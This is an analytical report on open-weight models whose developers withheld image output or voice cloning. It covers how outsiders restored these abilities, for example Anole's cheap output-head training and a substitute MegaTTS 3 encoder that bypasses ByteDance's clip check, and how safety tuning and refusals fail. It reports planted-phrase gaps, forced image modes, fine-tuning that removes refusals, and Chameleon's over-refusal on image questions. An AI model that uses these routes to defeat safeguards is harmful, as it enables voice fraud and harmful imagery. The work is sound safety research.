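The Anole team's copy also includes code for the decoder. One file, again with Meta's copyright notice, defines both an encoder and a decoder, and credits an older open-source project for them. The code alone doesn't show that Meta released the decoder's weights, because it replaces any missing weights with random numbers and would start without an error even if Meta had removed the decoder's. But a decoder with random weights produces noise, and Anole produced a recognisable image of a cup of coffee next to a croissant. The team must therefore have had a trained decoder, most likely from Meta's download.

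The evidence for masking is indirect but fairly strong. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, including the image tokens, so Meta did not delete the image rows from the output head, at least in this version. Yet the software returns only text, so it almost certainly masks the image tokens, although the documentation does not mention a mask. vLLM, another widely used program for running language models, also keeps the image tokens in its vocabulary for Chameleon. Its code has a step for turning images into tokens but none for the reverse.

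Meta's own inference code probably worked in a similar way, since the Anole team's copy has a setting that does this. But the team modified the code, so the copy doesn't prove that Meta published the image setting or show how Meta had set it. The instructions for Meta's repository, on Ecosyste.ms, don't resolve this. They list the inference code, a set of test prompts and a browser tool for viewing "multimodal model inputs and outputs". The word "outputs" suggests that the tool could display generated pictures, but Meta may have built it for internal use and left the description unchanged.

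It is unclear whether Meta also altered Chameleon's weights. Lee and colleagues at Meta timed a version that still generated images. Chern and colleagues fine-tuned the public version to generate images, and they trained exactly the rows of weights that a developer would wipe to stop image output. This suggests that Meta may have wiped those rows, but does not prove it.

Meta's safety tuning may instead have weakened the rows as a side effect, particularly if all the answers in its examples were text. Or the rows may have been intact, and the training only improved the pictures or made the model more likely to start one. Chern and colleagues wrote that Chameleon's pre-training had "theoretically" equipped it to generate images, a word they probably wouldn't have used if they had already seen it do so. They don't report testing the public weights with the image tokens unmasked and no further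 training.

The success of their training is consistent with both explanations. They used about 6,000 images, which contain some six million image tokens, or more than 700 per code on average. Researchers often train a new last layer for a finished network on a similar number of examples per category, so the team could plausibly have rebuilt the rows from scratch. They could equally well have adjusted rows that already worked.

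To test this, someone could take Meta's original files, allow the image tokens, have the model generate 1,024 of them and decode them. A recognisable picture would mean that only the software had blocked image output, while noise would suggest that Meta had changed the weights. Checking whether the image rows are all zeros would be even quicker.

On current evidence, Meta most likely masked the image tokens and left the decoder in its own download, while Hugging Face's library supported only text. Meta may also have altered the output head. If this is right, "disabled" is a more accurate description than "not released", and the university that publishes a version with image output has a weaker defence under the licence.

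### Kyutai and the copied voice

Output modes are harder to define for speech. Kyutai, a French AI laboratory, has published text-to-speech models but left out the part that turns a sample of someone's voice into a voice the model can use.

Kyutai withheld voice cloning by publishing its speech model without the encoder. The encoder reduces a short recording to a set of numbers describing how the person sounds, and the speech model uses those numbers to read text aloud in that voice. Users can still generate speech with the ready-made voices Kyutai supplies, but without the encoder they can't add a voice from a recording. The obvious purpose is to make it harder to imitate people without their consent.

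By the definition used here, Kyutai withheld an input, not an output mode. The full system takes in a voice sample, and the published one does not. An output mode is a kind of data, and the published model produces speech. Copying a particular person's voice is a use of speech output, much as drawing a particular person's face is a use of image output.

Voice copying is better classed as a use of an output mode than as a mode itself, even though Kyutai's restriction on it is as blunt as Meta's decision to withhold every picture. A content restriction normally depends on the content, but the missing encoder prevents voice copying whatever the voice would say and whether or not its owner agrees. It stops a fraudster from imitating a bank manager, and it also stops a woman who is losing her speech to illness from preserving her own voice. This bluntness comes from the method, which a developer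 can use to withhold a whole output mode or a single use of one.

The two cases also differ in what an outsider can use to build a replacement for the missing part. Chameleon's release includes the encoder that matches the withheld decoder, so an outsider can make as many training examples as they like. Kyutai withheld the encoder but released the speech model and a limited number of finished voices. If the recordings behind those voices are public, an outsider can pair each recording with the numbers the encoder produced from it, though there may be too few pairs to train a good substitute.

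An outsider may be able to do without an encoder. They could start with the numbers for a ready-made voice and adjust them step by step, keeping the changes that make the speech model more likely to produce the neighbour's recording from a transcript of what she said. Researchers use a similar technique to get image generators to draw a particular object from a few photographs. This method would be slower than an encoder, since each new voice needs its own search, and the copy might not be very good. However, it would not change Kyutai's published weights.

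## How fine-tuning restores or adds an output mode

In July 2024, Chern and colleagues restored image output to the 7B Chameleon by training about 0.5% of its weights for half an hour, and they named the resulting model Anole. Researchers have since added image output to language models whose developers never trained them to generate images. This usually takes far more training, though in some designs the language model itself needs none.

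### What the Anole team trained

Chern and colleagues froze most of Chameleon's weights during training and updated only the rows of the output head that score image tokens. Those rows hold the 33.6 million weights counted earlier (8,192 tokens times 4,096 numbers each), which is consistent with the team's reported total of fewer than 40 million. Forty million weights would make about 9,765 rows, so the team may also have trained the rows for a few special tokens, such as the one that opens an image, but not the tens of thousands of rows for text.

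The team used 5,859 images from the art section of LAION-5B, a public dataset of images and captions from the web.

Training Anole took about 30 minutes on eight A100 chips, or four chip-hours. Such a chip rents for a few dollars an hour, so the training probably cost less than twenty dollars. VentureBeat reported five million chip-hours for Chameleon, over a million times as much. Meta's figure covers both sizes of Chameleon, and the Anole team changed only the smaller one, but even if the smaller model took a tenth of the total, the ratio would still be more than 100,000 to one.

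### Why so little was enough

At each step, the output head's only input is the transformer's list *h*. Suppose the model has drawn the top half of a coffee cup. The next patch could be white china, the edge of a handle or the table behind the cup. If *h* already distinguishes these cases, the output head only has to learn which codes go with each one. Otherwise, training the output head can't produce a convincing cup, because *h* lacks the information needed to choose the right codes.

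Meta's pre-training had already made *h* informative about the next patch. Whenever Chameleon predicted a patch wrongly, training adjusted the weights in all 32 of its layers, and Meta included those layers in the published files. The Anole team had to fit a last layer that turned *h* into patch predictions.

That is a much easier problem than training a network. At each position, the update to the row for image code *j* is

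$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,(p_j - y_j)\,h$$

where *p*ⱼ is the probability the model gave that code, *y*ⱼ is 1 if it was the right one and 0 otherwise, and *η* is a small step size. If the right code had a probability of 0.1, its row moves towards *h* by 0.9 of a step. A wrong code with a probability of 0.3 moves away by 0.3 of a step. Since the layers below are frozen, a given position always produces the same *h*, and the whole exercise amounts to logistic regression, a statistical method much older than deep learning. The error has no false bottoms in which the training could get stuck, which is not true when the layers below are changing too.

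Freezing also reduces the computation needed for training. When researchers train a whole network, they must trace errors back through every layer to work out how to adjust each one. The Anole team had to trace them only to the last layer.

The method also protects Chameleon's text output. Fine-tuning leaves the text rows and the layers below them unchanged, so every text token gets exactly the same score as before. The new image rows can affect text only by taking some of the probability, and masking the image tokens prevents that. Chern and colleagues wanted to add image output without damaging the model's other abilities, and training only the image rows comes close to guaranteeing this.

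However, training the last layer can't correct faults in earlier layers. If Chameleon's earlier layers represent hands poorly, Anole will draw hands poorly, and training its output head for longer won't fix this.

### How good Anole's pictures are

Chern and colleagues support their claims with examples they chose themselves. They show about fifteen single pictures, including a Tokyo street at night, a slice of pizza and dinosaurs in Times Square. They also show a few longer answers that mix pictures with text, such as an illustrated recipe for eggs. They report no benchmark results or comparisons with other image generators, and they do not say how many pictures they discarded.

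The examples are enough to show that image output came back. An image consists of 1,024 codes, each with 8,192 possible values, so a random sequence would not decode into a croissant. The examples are much weaker evidence of quality. The team lists following instructions precisely among the things it still hoped to improve, which suggests that Anole often failed to do so.

Even the chosen examples have flaws, and the easiest to check is in the text. Asked to introduce the Armenian city of Gyumri, Anole offers a picture of its "Mother Cathedral of the 3rd century", but a cathedral of that date would be older than Armenia's conversion to Christianity. If the argument above is right, the fine-tuning did not cause this mistake, because it did not change Chameleon's text scores.

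A second group fine-tuned Chameleon to give answers that mix text and images, using its own dataset of such exchanges. Align-Anything's *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline*, the group's own document, describes the resulting model, AA-Chameleon-7B-Plus, as much better at this kind of task. Both groups went ahead despite the missing software, but users of this model, like those of leloy's copy of Anole, had to install a modified version of Hugging Face's library.

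### What Lumina-mGPT bought with more training

Liu and colleagues wanted photorealistic pictures, and the frozen layers were not good enough to produce them. Their Lumina-mGPT, published in August 2024, starts from the same Chameleon models as Anole but trains them on ten million pairs of images and descriptions, about 1,700 times as many pictures as the Anole team used. Training the 7B model took 32 A100 chips seven days, or 5,376 chip-hours. That is over 1,300 times Anole's total, but only about 0.1% of what Meta used to train Chameleon.

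Part of the fine-tuning dealt with image size and shape. Chameleon draws only squares of 512 by 512 pixels. Liu and colleagues trained their model in three stages, on pictures with about the area of a square 512, then 768, then 1,024 pixels on a side. Small pictures are quick to process, so the model could learn from many of them what things look like and how pictures are arranged. It needed fewer large ones, which mainly taught it fine detail. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 4,096 image tokens, as many as Chameleon's entire sequence could hold.

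Pictures of different shapes caused a problem that Chameleon never had, because a string of tokens doesn't show where one row of patches ends and the next begins. A 512 by 512 pixel square and a 1,024 by 256 banner, for example, both produce 1,024 tokens. Liu and colleagues added tokens before the picture to give its height and width, and another to mark the end of each row.

They also removed the prompt from one training example in ten, because their model, like Chameleon, runs both with and without the prompt at each step. If an image token scores *l* with the prompt and *l′* without it, the software uses

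$$l_{\text{cfg}} = l + s\,(l - l')$$

Liu and colleagues usually set *s* to 4. A token that scores 2 with the prompt and 1 without it then ends up at 6, while one that scores 2 either way stays at 2. The image therefore follows the prompt more closely, but they found that setting *s* too high makes the image worse.

Training the whole model brought risks that the Anole team had avoided. A network can lose old abilities as it learns new ones, so Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary text and image descriptions into the data. Training was also unstable, and without a small penalty on large scores, the scores surged and the errors grew.

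Unlike the Anole team, the Lumina-mGPT team tested its model on benchmarks. GenEval scores pictures from 0 to 1 on whether they contain what the prompt asked for, such as the right objects in the right number and colours. Lumina-mGPT scored 0.56 and Chameleon 0.39. The public Chameleon doesn't make pictures, so the 0.39 must come from a version that Meta kept. Outsiders had therefore restored the withheld output mode and, at least on this test, surpassed the developer's own version. Lumina-mGPT roughly matched SDXL, a widely used diffusion model that scored 0.55, but scored below DALL·E 3, at 0.67.

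It is unclear how much of this came from Chameleon. The Lumina team had trained a diffusion model, Lumina-Next, on the same images and descriptions. It scored 0.46 and was also much worse at writing words in pictures. Liu and colleagues credit Chameleon's pre-training on mixed text and images for the difference in lettering. They may be right, but the two models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show whether pre-training was the cause.

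The Lumina-mGPT paper also reports that its model understands images much better than Chameleon does. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, it gives scores of 32.2 for Lumina-mGPT and 19.8 for Chameleon. I would be wary of this comparison, if only because another team's score for Chameleon is higher than both.

In *MetaMorph*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2024) ran the public Chameleon on the English version of the test and got 35.7. The two teams may have used different questions or prompts, but the gain could be much smaller than it looks, or even zero.

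Lumina-mGPT sometimes gives people and animals impossible limbs, and a large picture can take minutes to generate. It also uses Chameleon's image tokeniser, which reproduces faces and lettering poorly.

### Restoring an output mode and adding one

Fine-tuning restores an output mode in a published model if the developer had originally trained the model to produce that kind of output, and adds one if nobody had. Anole and Lumina-mGPT both restore Chameleon's image generation, although Lumina-mGPT also produces larger pictures and scores better than the original Chameleon.

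Meta had trained Chameleon's layers to predict image patches, and the Anole team relied on that training. On Anole's Hugging Face page, the team lists image generation among the "newly added capabilities". This is a fair description for someone who downloads both models, because only Anole generates images. It would also help the team's case under Meta's licence.

Restoring a mode should take less training than adding one, because an outsider who restores a mode can reuse what the developer already trained, while an outsider who adds one has to get the ability from somewhere else. Experiments on models that never made images only partly support this.

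### Teaching a text model to make images

MetaMorph starts from Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only language model from Meta. Tong and colleagues trained it to take in and produce images. An existing image encoder, SigLIP, turns each picture into 64 lists of numbers, without the codebook that Chameleon uses. A small added layer feeds these lists into the language model. A second output layer, alongside the one for text, predicts the next list when the model is making a picture.

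There are no codes to choose between, so the training can't use the probability of the right one. It compares the predicted list *v̂* with the encoder's list *v* by the angle between them:

$$\cos(\hat v, v) = \frac{\hat v \cdot v}{\lVert \hat v \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the two lists equals 1 when they point in the same direction, and training pushes it upwards. A separate diffusion model then turns the 64 lists into pixels. For this step, Tong and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to accept SigLIP's numbers instead of a written prompt.

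The diffusion model does much of the drawing, since 64 lists of numbers can't specify every detail of an image, but the language model determines what the picture shows. When Tong and colleagues asked for the animal that a monarch caterpillar turns into, they got a picture of a butterfly. The diffusion model did not receive the question, so the language model must have worked out the answer.

The team also measured how many examples it takes to train the language model. They used 1,000 to five million captioned images, either alone or together with their other data, which was mostly questions and answers about images and videos. They scored the results by FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs; a lower score means a closer match.

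| Images with descriptions | FID, trained on these alone | FID, trained with the other data too |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 115.0 | 68.5 |
| 5,000 | 116.4 | 19.2 |
| 200,000 | 110.7 | 15.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 52.8 | 14.4 |
| 5,000,000 | 27.7 | 14.3 |

Training Llama on five thousand images alone, slightly fewer than Anole used, taught it almost nothing about making pictures. Llama learned to make reasonably accurate pictures when the same images were combined with other data, including about seven million questions and answers about images. The image count therefore greatly understates the amount of training data involved.

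Tong and colleagues then kept the number of descriptions at 200,000 and added each other kind of data separately. Questions about images lowered the FID from 110.5 to 18.9, and questions about videos lowered it to 26.5. Training the model to predict frames of plain video lowered it only to 84.7, and pairs of pictures from before and after an edit only to 97.5. Surprisingly, practice in answering questions helped much more than practice in predicting pictures, though the question sets were also very large.

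This result matters for developers who plan to withhold image output by never training it. A published model that takes images as input has already been trained extensively to answer questions about them. If the result carries over, an outsider could add image output to such a model with a fairly small number of descriptions. However, Tong and colleagues trained on all their data together, rather than teaching a finished image-reading model to make images, so adding image output afterwards might take more descriptions than their result suggests.

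The final MetaMorph has an FID of 11.8, against 26.7 for Chameleon, but not all of this advantage comes from the language model. *Bifrost-1* (2025) points out that FID depends heavily on which diffusion model generates the images. Comparing MetaMorph with Chameleon therefore partly compares Stable Diffusion with Chameleon's decoder.

### Adding images without changing the language model

In *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries*, Pan, Shukla and colleagues (2025) do not train the language model at all. Their largest version uses Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which takes in images and text and produces only text. After the user's prompt, they add 256 extra inputs, which are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any word. As these inputs pass through the model, they pick up information about the prompt, much as the words of a follow-up question would.

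A new network called a connector translates the multimodal model's output into a form that a diffusion model can use to draw the picture. Training adjusts the connector, the diffusion model and the extra inputs. Pan and colleagues trained these on 25 million public images with captions, going through the full set eight times.

In a smaller test version with 64 of the extra inputs, random inputs gave a GenEval score of 0.35 and trained ones 0.56. Training the language model made much less difference, raising the score from 0.56 to 0.58 with the diffusion model frozen. When Pan and colleagues trained the diffusion model, the score was 0.61 whether or not they also trained the language model. If the language model stays frozen, it also answers questions about images exactly as well as before.

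The full version scored 0.80 on GenEval, against 0.39 for Chameleon, although Pan and colleagues first used software to rewrite the prompts, which tends to raise scores. It can also use the language model's knowledge. For example, a request for the flag of the country where Yellowstone National Park is located produces the American flag.

The language model itself still has no image output. It produces numbers that the diffusion model turns into a picture, and removing the diffusion model would leave Qwen2.5-VL unchanged. But a user of the combined system can ask for a picture and get one. The two models are also more closely connected than a chatbot and an image generator that receives only a written description, because the diffusion model receives much more information than a caption could hold.

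Several other groups have taken similar approaches. *X-Fusion* (2025) also keeps the language model frozen, to avoid the computation needed to train one from scratch. *Bifrost-1* connects a multimodal language model to a diffusion model and compares the result with systems that learn to generate images within the language model itself. One of these, Janus-Pro 7B, started from a text model and used 194 million training examples. Pan and colleagues matched its GenEval score of 0.80 with about an eighth as many examples, again using rewritten prompts. MoETok (2026) shows that researchers are still pursuing the more demanding approach of generating images within the language model.

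### Whether the line is sharp

The four main cases compare as follows.

| Model | Starting point | What the team trained | Images with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anole | Chameleon 7B, originally trained to make images | 33.6 million weights in the output head | 5,859 |
| Lumina-mGPT | The same | The whole model | 10 million |
| MetaMorph | Llama 3.1 8B, text only | The language model, two new layers and a diffusion model | Up to 5 million, plus other data |
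| MetaQuery-XL | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, image input and text output | 256 extra inputs, a connector and a diffusion model | 25 million |

Restoring image output can take much less data and training than adding it, but it does not always. Anole, which restored it, needed by far the least, with a few thousand images and an adjustment to one layer. No team that added image output managed with so little. Lumina-mGPT also restored image output, but it used more images with descriptions than MetaMorph, which added it. The data and training a project needs depend at least as much on how good the pictures have to be as on whether the model could once make them.

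The developer's training either rewarded the model for predicting images or it didn't, and in principle the developer can look up which. An outsider may not know, but can get a good idea in about an afternoon by repeating the Anole experiment, which means training only the last layer and freezing the rest. If recognisable pictures appear, the ability was already there.

This test could give an unclear result for a model that took images as input throughout its training but never had to predict one. Its layers would hold a lot of information about images, and some of that might happen to be useful for drawing. If the model produced a blurred, half-recognisable picture, the ability would be neither clearly restored nor clearly new. No one appears to have tried this, but MetaMorph's results suggest that such a model would at least learn to generate images quickly.

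The two approaches also differ in where the ability comes from. Anole recovered an ability that Meta had built and decided not to release. MetaMorph and MetaQuery generate images with diffusion models that anyone could already download, so outsiders mainly gain the language model's knowledge of what to put in the picture. A developer worried about photorealistic forgeries may therefore care a lot about the first approach and little about the second, even when the second produces better pictures.

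Adding an output mode will probably keep getting easier as free image generators and training methods improve. Restoring one already takes so little work, at least when the weights are as intact as Chameleon's, that it can't get much easier.

### MegaTTS 3 and the missing speech encoder

Like Kyutai, ByteDance published a speech model without its encoder. The model, MegaTTS 3, reads text aloud and can imitate a voice from a short recording. The reason given on its Hugging Face page for withholding the encoder is "security issues". An outsider reportedly replaced the encoder without fine-tuning the model itself.

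ByteDance's approach is less restrictive than Kyutai's because it lets researchers submit voice clips of up to 24 seconds. The company checks each clip for safety problems and can refuse it. If it accepts the clip, it runs it through its own encoder and publishes the resulting file, which anyone can use with the model.

Some users objected. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, twpc asked ByteDance to publish the encoder, arguing that outsiders could then help find and fix its weaknesses. That argument works well for software faults but is less convincing here, because the danger is that the encoder works as intended and copies someone's voice without their consent.

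According to a public demonstration, Hugging Face's *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, a user called ACoderPassBy made an unofficial substitute encoder. Visitors can upload a recording and hear new text in the same voice. The demonstration's creator calls it "by no means the best voice cloning solution" but says it works pretty well for some purposes, and asks people not to abuse it. There are no measurements of how closely the copies resemble the originals, so the demonstration is evidence that voice copying came back in some form, but not that it matches ByteDance's own version.

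As with Kyutai's model, the missing part handled an input, so the outsider did not restore an output mode. The effect on ByteDance's check is much the same, however, because anyone who uses the substitute can copy a voice without submitting the clip to the company.

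## What safety tuning covers, and whether it lasts

Half an hour of training enabled Anole to generate images, but Chern and colleagues state that they did not tune its image output for safety. They ask users to be cautious and to report worrying behaviour. Anole did, however, start from a model that Meta had described as safety tuned. Whether that earlier tuning offers any protection against harmful images depends on what safety tuning changes in a model and how much of that change survives further training.

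### Collecting harmful requests and writing safe answers

Developers begin by collecting requests that the model should not fulfil. A list of sentences is enough for a model that takes only text. If it also takes pictures, the harm can be in the words, the picture or both, or it can come only from combining them. A photograph of a neighbour's burglar alarm is harmless, and so is the question "How do I switch this off?", but a model that answers the two together may be helping a burglar.

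*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) introduced VLGuard, which it describes as the first public safety dataset for models that handle both images and text. The training set has 2,000 images, 977 of them harmful. For each harmful image, GPT-4 wrote one request and an answer explaining what was wrong with the image. For each harmless image, it wrote an ordinary request with a helpful answer and a harmful request with a safe answer.

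*Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) reproduces an example from VLGuard that uses a picture of a beer. The user asks for the brand, and the answer names it. The user then asks how to make a fake ID to buy some, and the answer is a refusal. The picture is the same both times, so to get both answers right, the model has to consider the question rather than refuse whenever it sees alcohol.

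Flat refusals are easy to write, but they don't explain what was wrong with the request. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) instead uses an AI model to write answers that first explain why a request is harmful and then respond safely. Some requests include two images, which the model being tuned has to consider together. The aim is presumably to make that model practise working out the harm, rather than just memorise the first few words of a refusal.

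### Training on the answers

The developer then fine-tunes the model on the requests and safe answers. For each pair, training drives down

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the whole request, including any image tokens. The safe answer has *T* tokens, and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. *p*_θ is the probability that the model, with weights *θ*, assigns to that token, given the request and the earlier tokens of the answer. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the minus sign makes the total positive or zero. The total shrinks as the safe answer becomes more likely.

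This is the same calculation as in pre-training, except that the sum covers only the answer, so training does not reward the model for predicting the request.

The first token of the answer matters a great deal. If a safe answer begins with "Sorry" and the untuned model gives that word a probability of 2%, the word adds 3.9 to the total loss. If tuning raises the probability to 90%, it adds 0.1. The model then produces the rest of the refusal fairly easily, because an opening apology is usually followed by a refusal.

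*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a safety-tuned language model. When given 630 harmful written requests, the model assigned 94% of the probability for its first token to tokens that typically begin a refusal.

Many developers add a stage called preference training. A person or another model compares two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. In a common method, direct preference optimisation, the loss for each pair is

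$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where *y*⁺ is the chosen answer, *y*⁻ the rejected one, and *p*_ref the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how much a given difference counts. The loss falls when the model makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the copy, than the rejected one.

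Preference training can use bad answers as well as good ones, and the bad answers don't have to be dangerous. For example, if someone asks which household cleaners are safe around a cat, the rejected answer can be a needless refusal. Training on that example makes the model less likely to refuse such questions.

### Testing the result

A safety test has to check for both harmful answers and needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. VLGuard sets aside 1,000 images for testing. Harmful requests about harmless images show whether the model recognises danger in words, and harmful images show whether it recognises danger in pictures. Harmless requests about harmless images can show whether it still helps.

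Judging thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use another AI model as the judge. Peng and colleagues have a model judge each answer twice, once alone and once with a summary of what the user was trying to do. Advice to open a panel and disconnect the red wire seems harmless unless the summary shows that the panel belongs to high-voltage equipment. A graphic picture of a wound, however, can be unacceptable whatever the user wanted. The model agreed with human reviewers about 94% of the time, though it did worse on edited pictures when it had no information about the request.

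### What text answers leave out

VLGuard is for models that generate text but not images, so its answers are all text. If a developer tuned Chameleon on data of this kind, every *y*ₜ in the loss would be a text token, and any harmful pictures would appear only in the request *x*. The model would be trained to write a refusal after seeing a harmful picture, but not to choose image tokens that make a harmless picture instead of a harmful one.

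Safety tuning on text, like any other fine-tuning on text, makes the model less likely to generate images, but it reduces harmless images, such as a picture of a teapot, as much as forged photographs.

To teach the model what to draw, the developer would need training answers that contain pictures. For example, the developer could pair a request for a gory battle scene with a bloodless painting, or use preference training to compare two paintings of the battle. Such examples cost more to produce than written refusals. For some material, such as images of child abuse, the developer could not lawfully make or keep the rejected example.

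However, safety tuning on text answers can give some protection against harmful pictures. A model like Chameleon begins its answer to a drawing request with either a word or the token that opens an image. If tuning has made the model likely to begin with a refusal, the answer can end before the picture starts. The tuning data must include harmful drawing requests, but the answers can all be written refusals.

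This protection works only if the model recognises from the request that the picture would be harmful and the software lets the model choose how its answer begins. Some image software inserts the token that opens an image itself as soon as the user asks for a picture. The next token can then only be part of an image, so the model cannot write a refusal.

### An experiment with a harmless stand-in

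Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, tested both conditions on Janus-Pro, an open model with seven billion parameters that takes in and generates images. They used pictures of feet as a harmless substitute for forbidden content. First they trained the model to draw feet when a prompt mentioned the rare phrase "secondary balance units". Then they trained it, using only text answers, to refuse requests for pictures of feet and accept other requests. The refusal examples included deliberate misspellings, but not the rare phrase. The team repeated the experiment with three random starting points.

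The tuned models refused 89% of requests that asked for feet in plain words, and accepted every request for something harmless, such as a bench. They refused only 24% of requests that used a rare phrase instead. The models could also still draw feet in Janus-Pro's standard image mode, in which the software starts the image.

Text-only tuning protected against unwanted pictures fairly well, as long as the model could refuse first and the request used familiar words. It did not remove the model's ability to draw them. The experiment doesn't show how often such gaps occur in practice, because the researchers planted the phrase themselves. Refusal rates varied a lot between the three runs, although the rare phrase produced fewer refusals in all of them.

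A multimodal model can draw something from memory that it can't describe accurately, which may explain part of the gap. Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They checked both against the same list of details. About 45% of the details were wrong or missing in the descriptions, compared with about 6% in the drawings.

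They found a similar gap after training Janus-Pro to draw 600 invented people from their names. The model usually drew each person with the right hair and eyes, but did little better than guessing when asked about those features in words. This is less surprising than the poster result, since the model had only been trained to draw these people. But a safety-tuned model that has only been trained to write refusals has likewise been trained in just one output mode, in its case text rather than images.

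### How safe the public Chameleon is

Meta's announcement and Hugging Face's tip about rewording refused questions show that Chameleon had safety tuning and that it sometimes refuses too much, but neither gives measurements. Peng and colleagues later included Chameleon in Uni-SafeBench, a set of 2,939 harmful requests covering seven tasks. Chameleon could attempt only five of the tasks because the other two require image output.

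| What is harmful | Requests | Refused | Judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with no image | 630 | 45.6% | 99.8% |
| Text and image | 455 | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Image only | 467 | 94.4% | 98.9% |
| Text only, with an image | 454 | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| The combination | 314 | 93.0% | 99.0% |

Overall, 99.3% of Chameleon's answers were safe, the highest of the 16 models tested. GPT-4o scored 94.6%. The last two columns differ because an answer can be safe without being a refusal, for instance if the model changes the subject.

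Chameleon was also the worst of the models at answering questions about images. It got 24.5% on MMBench, which is between the two scores that other teams had reported and close to what guessing would get on four-option questions. Peng and colleagues blame indiscriminate refusal. This is plausible, because the table shows that Chameleon refused harmful requests about twice as often when they came with an image. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge in text, it scored 50.8%, almost the same as DeepSeek's 7B model, an ordinary chatbot of similar size, so the problem seems to have affected image questions in particular.

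But Uni-SafeBench contains only harmful requests, so it can't measure how often Chameleon refuses harmless ones. Chameleon's low MMBench score could come from refusals, misread pictures, or both. Counting the refusals among its wrong answers would show how much they contributed.

The 99.3% figure applies only to text output, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Anole's images. The Anole team left the text part of the output head unchanged, so when a request looks harmful, the model should still score a refusal well above other text. But their training raised the scores of image tokens. If it also raised the score of the token that opens an image, Anole might generate an image where Chameleon would have refused. The Lumina-mGPT team retrained all of Chameleon's weights, so Lumina-mGPT's refusals are even harder to predict.

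### Safety tests of models that make pictures

Other open models give some idea of what happens when image output is available. On Uni-SafeBench, the open models that could generate images refused none of the 390 requests for harmful images. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the models generating images separately from the written conversation, where a refusal could appear. Aerni and colleagues found the same problem in Janus-Pro's image mode.

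The judge nevertheless rated about two-thirds of Janus-Pro's pictures as safe, and about three-quarters of those from JanusFlow, a related model. Some of this apparent safety may come from poor drawing. Bagel, another open model, did best on requests that threatened someone's privacy, with 82% of its pictures rated safe, but Peng and colleagues point out that it may be bad at drawing recognisable people. If so, a better version of Bagel with the same safety tuning would be more dangerous.

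*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared picture and text output directly, using 6,802 test cases. Three AI judges rated each result, and their average ratings closely matched those of human reviewers. The table gives the percentage of responses to written requests that the judges considered harmful.

| Model | Picture output | Text output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 36.4% |
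| Bagel | 66.8% | 54.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% |
| Show-o | 60.6% | 15.5% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 43.1% |

Most models did worse with pictures, some much worse. GPT-5's highest rate, 34.8%, came from requests to combine two pictures. Each part of these requests was meant to look innocent, so a filter that examines the pictures one at a time could miss the danger.

The picture and text results are not fully comparable. Lee and colleagues built the picture requests from 781 harmful scenarios and the text requests from 1,226 others, and the picture scenarios may have been harder to refuse. The Gemini figures also come from two models, one for pictures and one for text. These problems probably don't explain a gap as large as GPT-5's, but they make the smaller gaps hard to interpret.

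The percentages also depend heavily on the benchmark. About a third of Janus-Pro's pictures were unsafe on Uni-SafeBench, compared with nearly two-thirds on UniSAFE. UniSAFE uses requests written to sound natural rather than blatantly harmful, which may explain part of the difference.

UniSAFE also recorded where refusals came from. When GPT-5 refused to write something, the model itself usually wrote the refusal. When GPT-5 or Gemini refused to make a picture, the refusal always came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request and returned an error or nothing. Two of the best-resourced developers were evidently relying on checks outside the model to stop harmful pictures.

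Researchers are also developing safety methods for generated images. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) has a multimodal model sort generated images into safe and harmful, then uses the results to build a safer codebook of image tokens. The method reduced harmful content in seven categories without a significant loss of quality, and worked on models of several sizes.

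*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) finds a pattern in the internal representations of a language model, Mistral-7B, that separates safe from unsafe requests, and translates it into a form that an image generator can use. Strengthening the pattern reduced harmful images in every generator tested. It also made images match their prompts less well, slightly in Flux1-Schnell and more sharply in Z-Image.

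What a text model has learned about harm can therefore help with pictures, but in this experiment researchers had to transfer it deliberately. Both methods also work during generation, so someone running a downloaded model could leave them out.

### Whether refusals survive further training in text models

The strongest evidence on durability comes from models that produce only text. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous others could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that further training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving the model's abilities. The researchers assumed a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but they also cite earlier work that removed refusals from other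 open models by ordinary fine-tuning.

OpenAI therefore did not count on refusals when it assessed the release. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, which OpenAI offered to the public without releasing its weights. The retrained model, which would no longer refuse, did less well than o3 overall, although the two were about level on a set of outside biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this model did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High" in either field.

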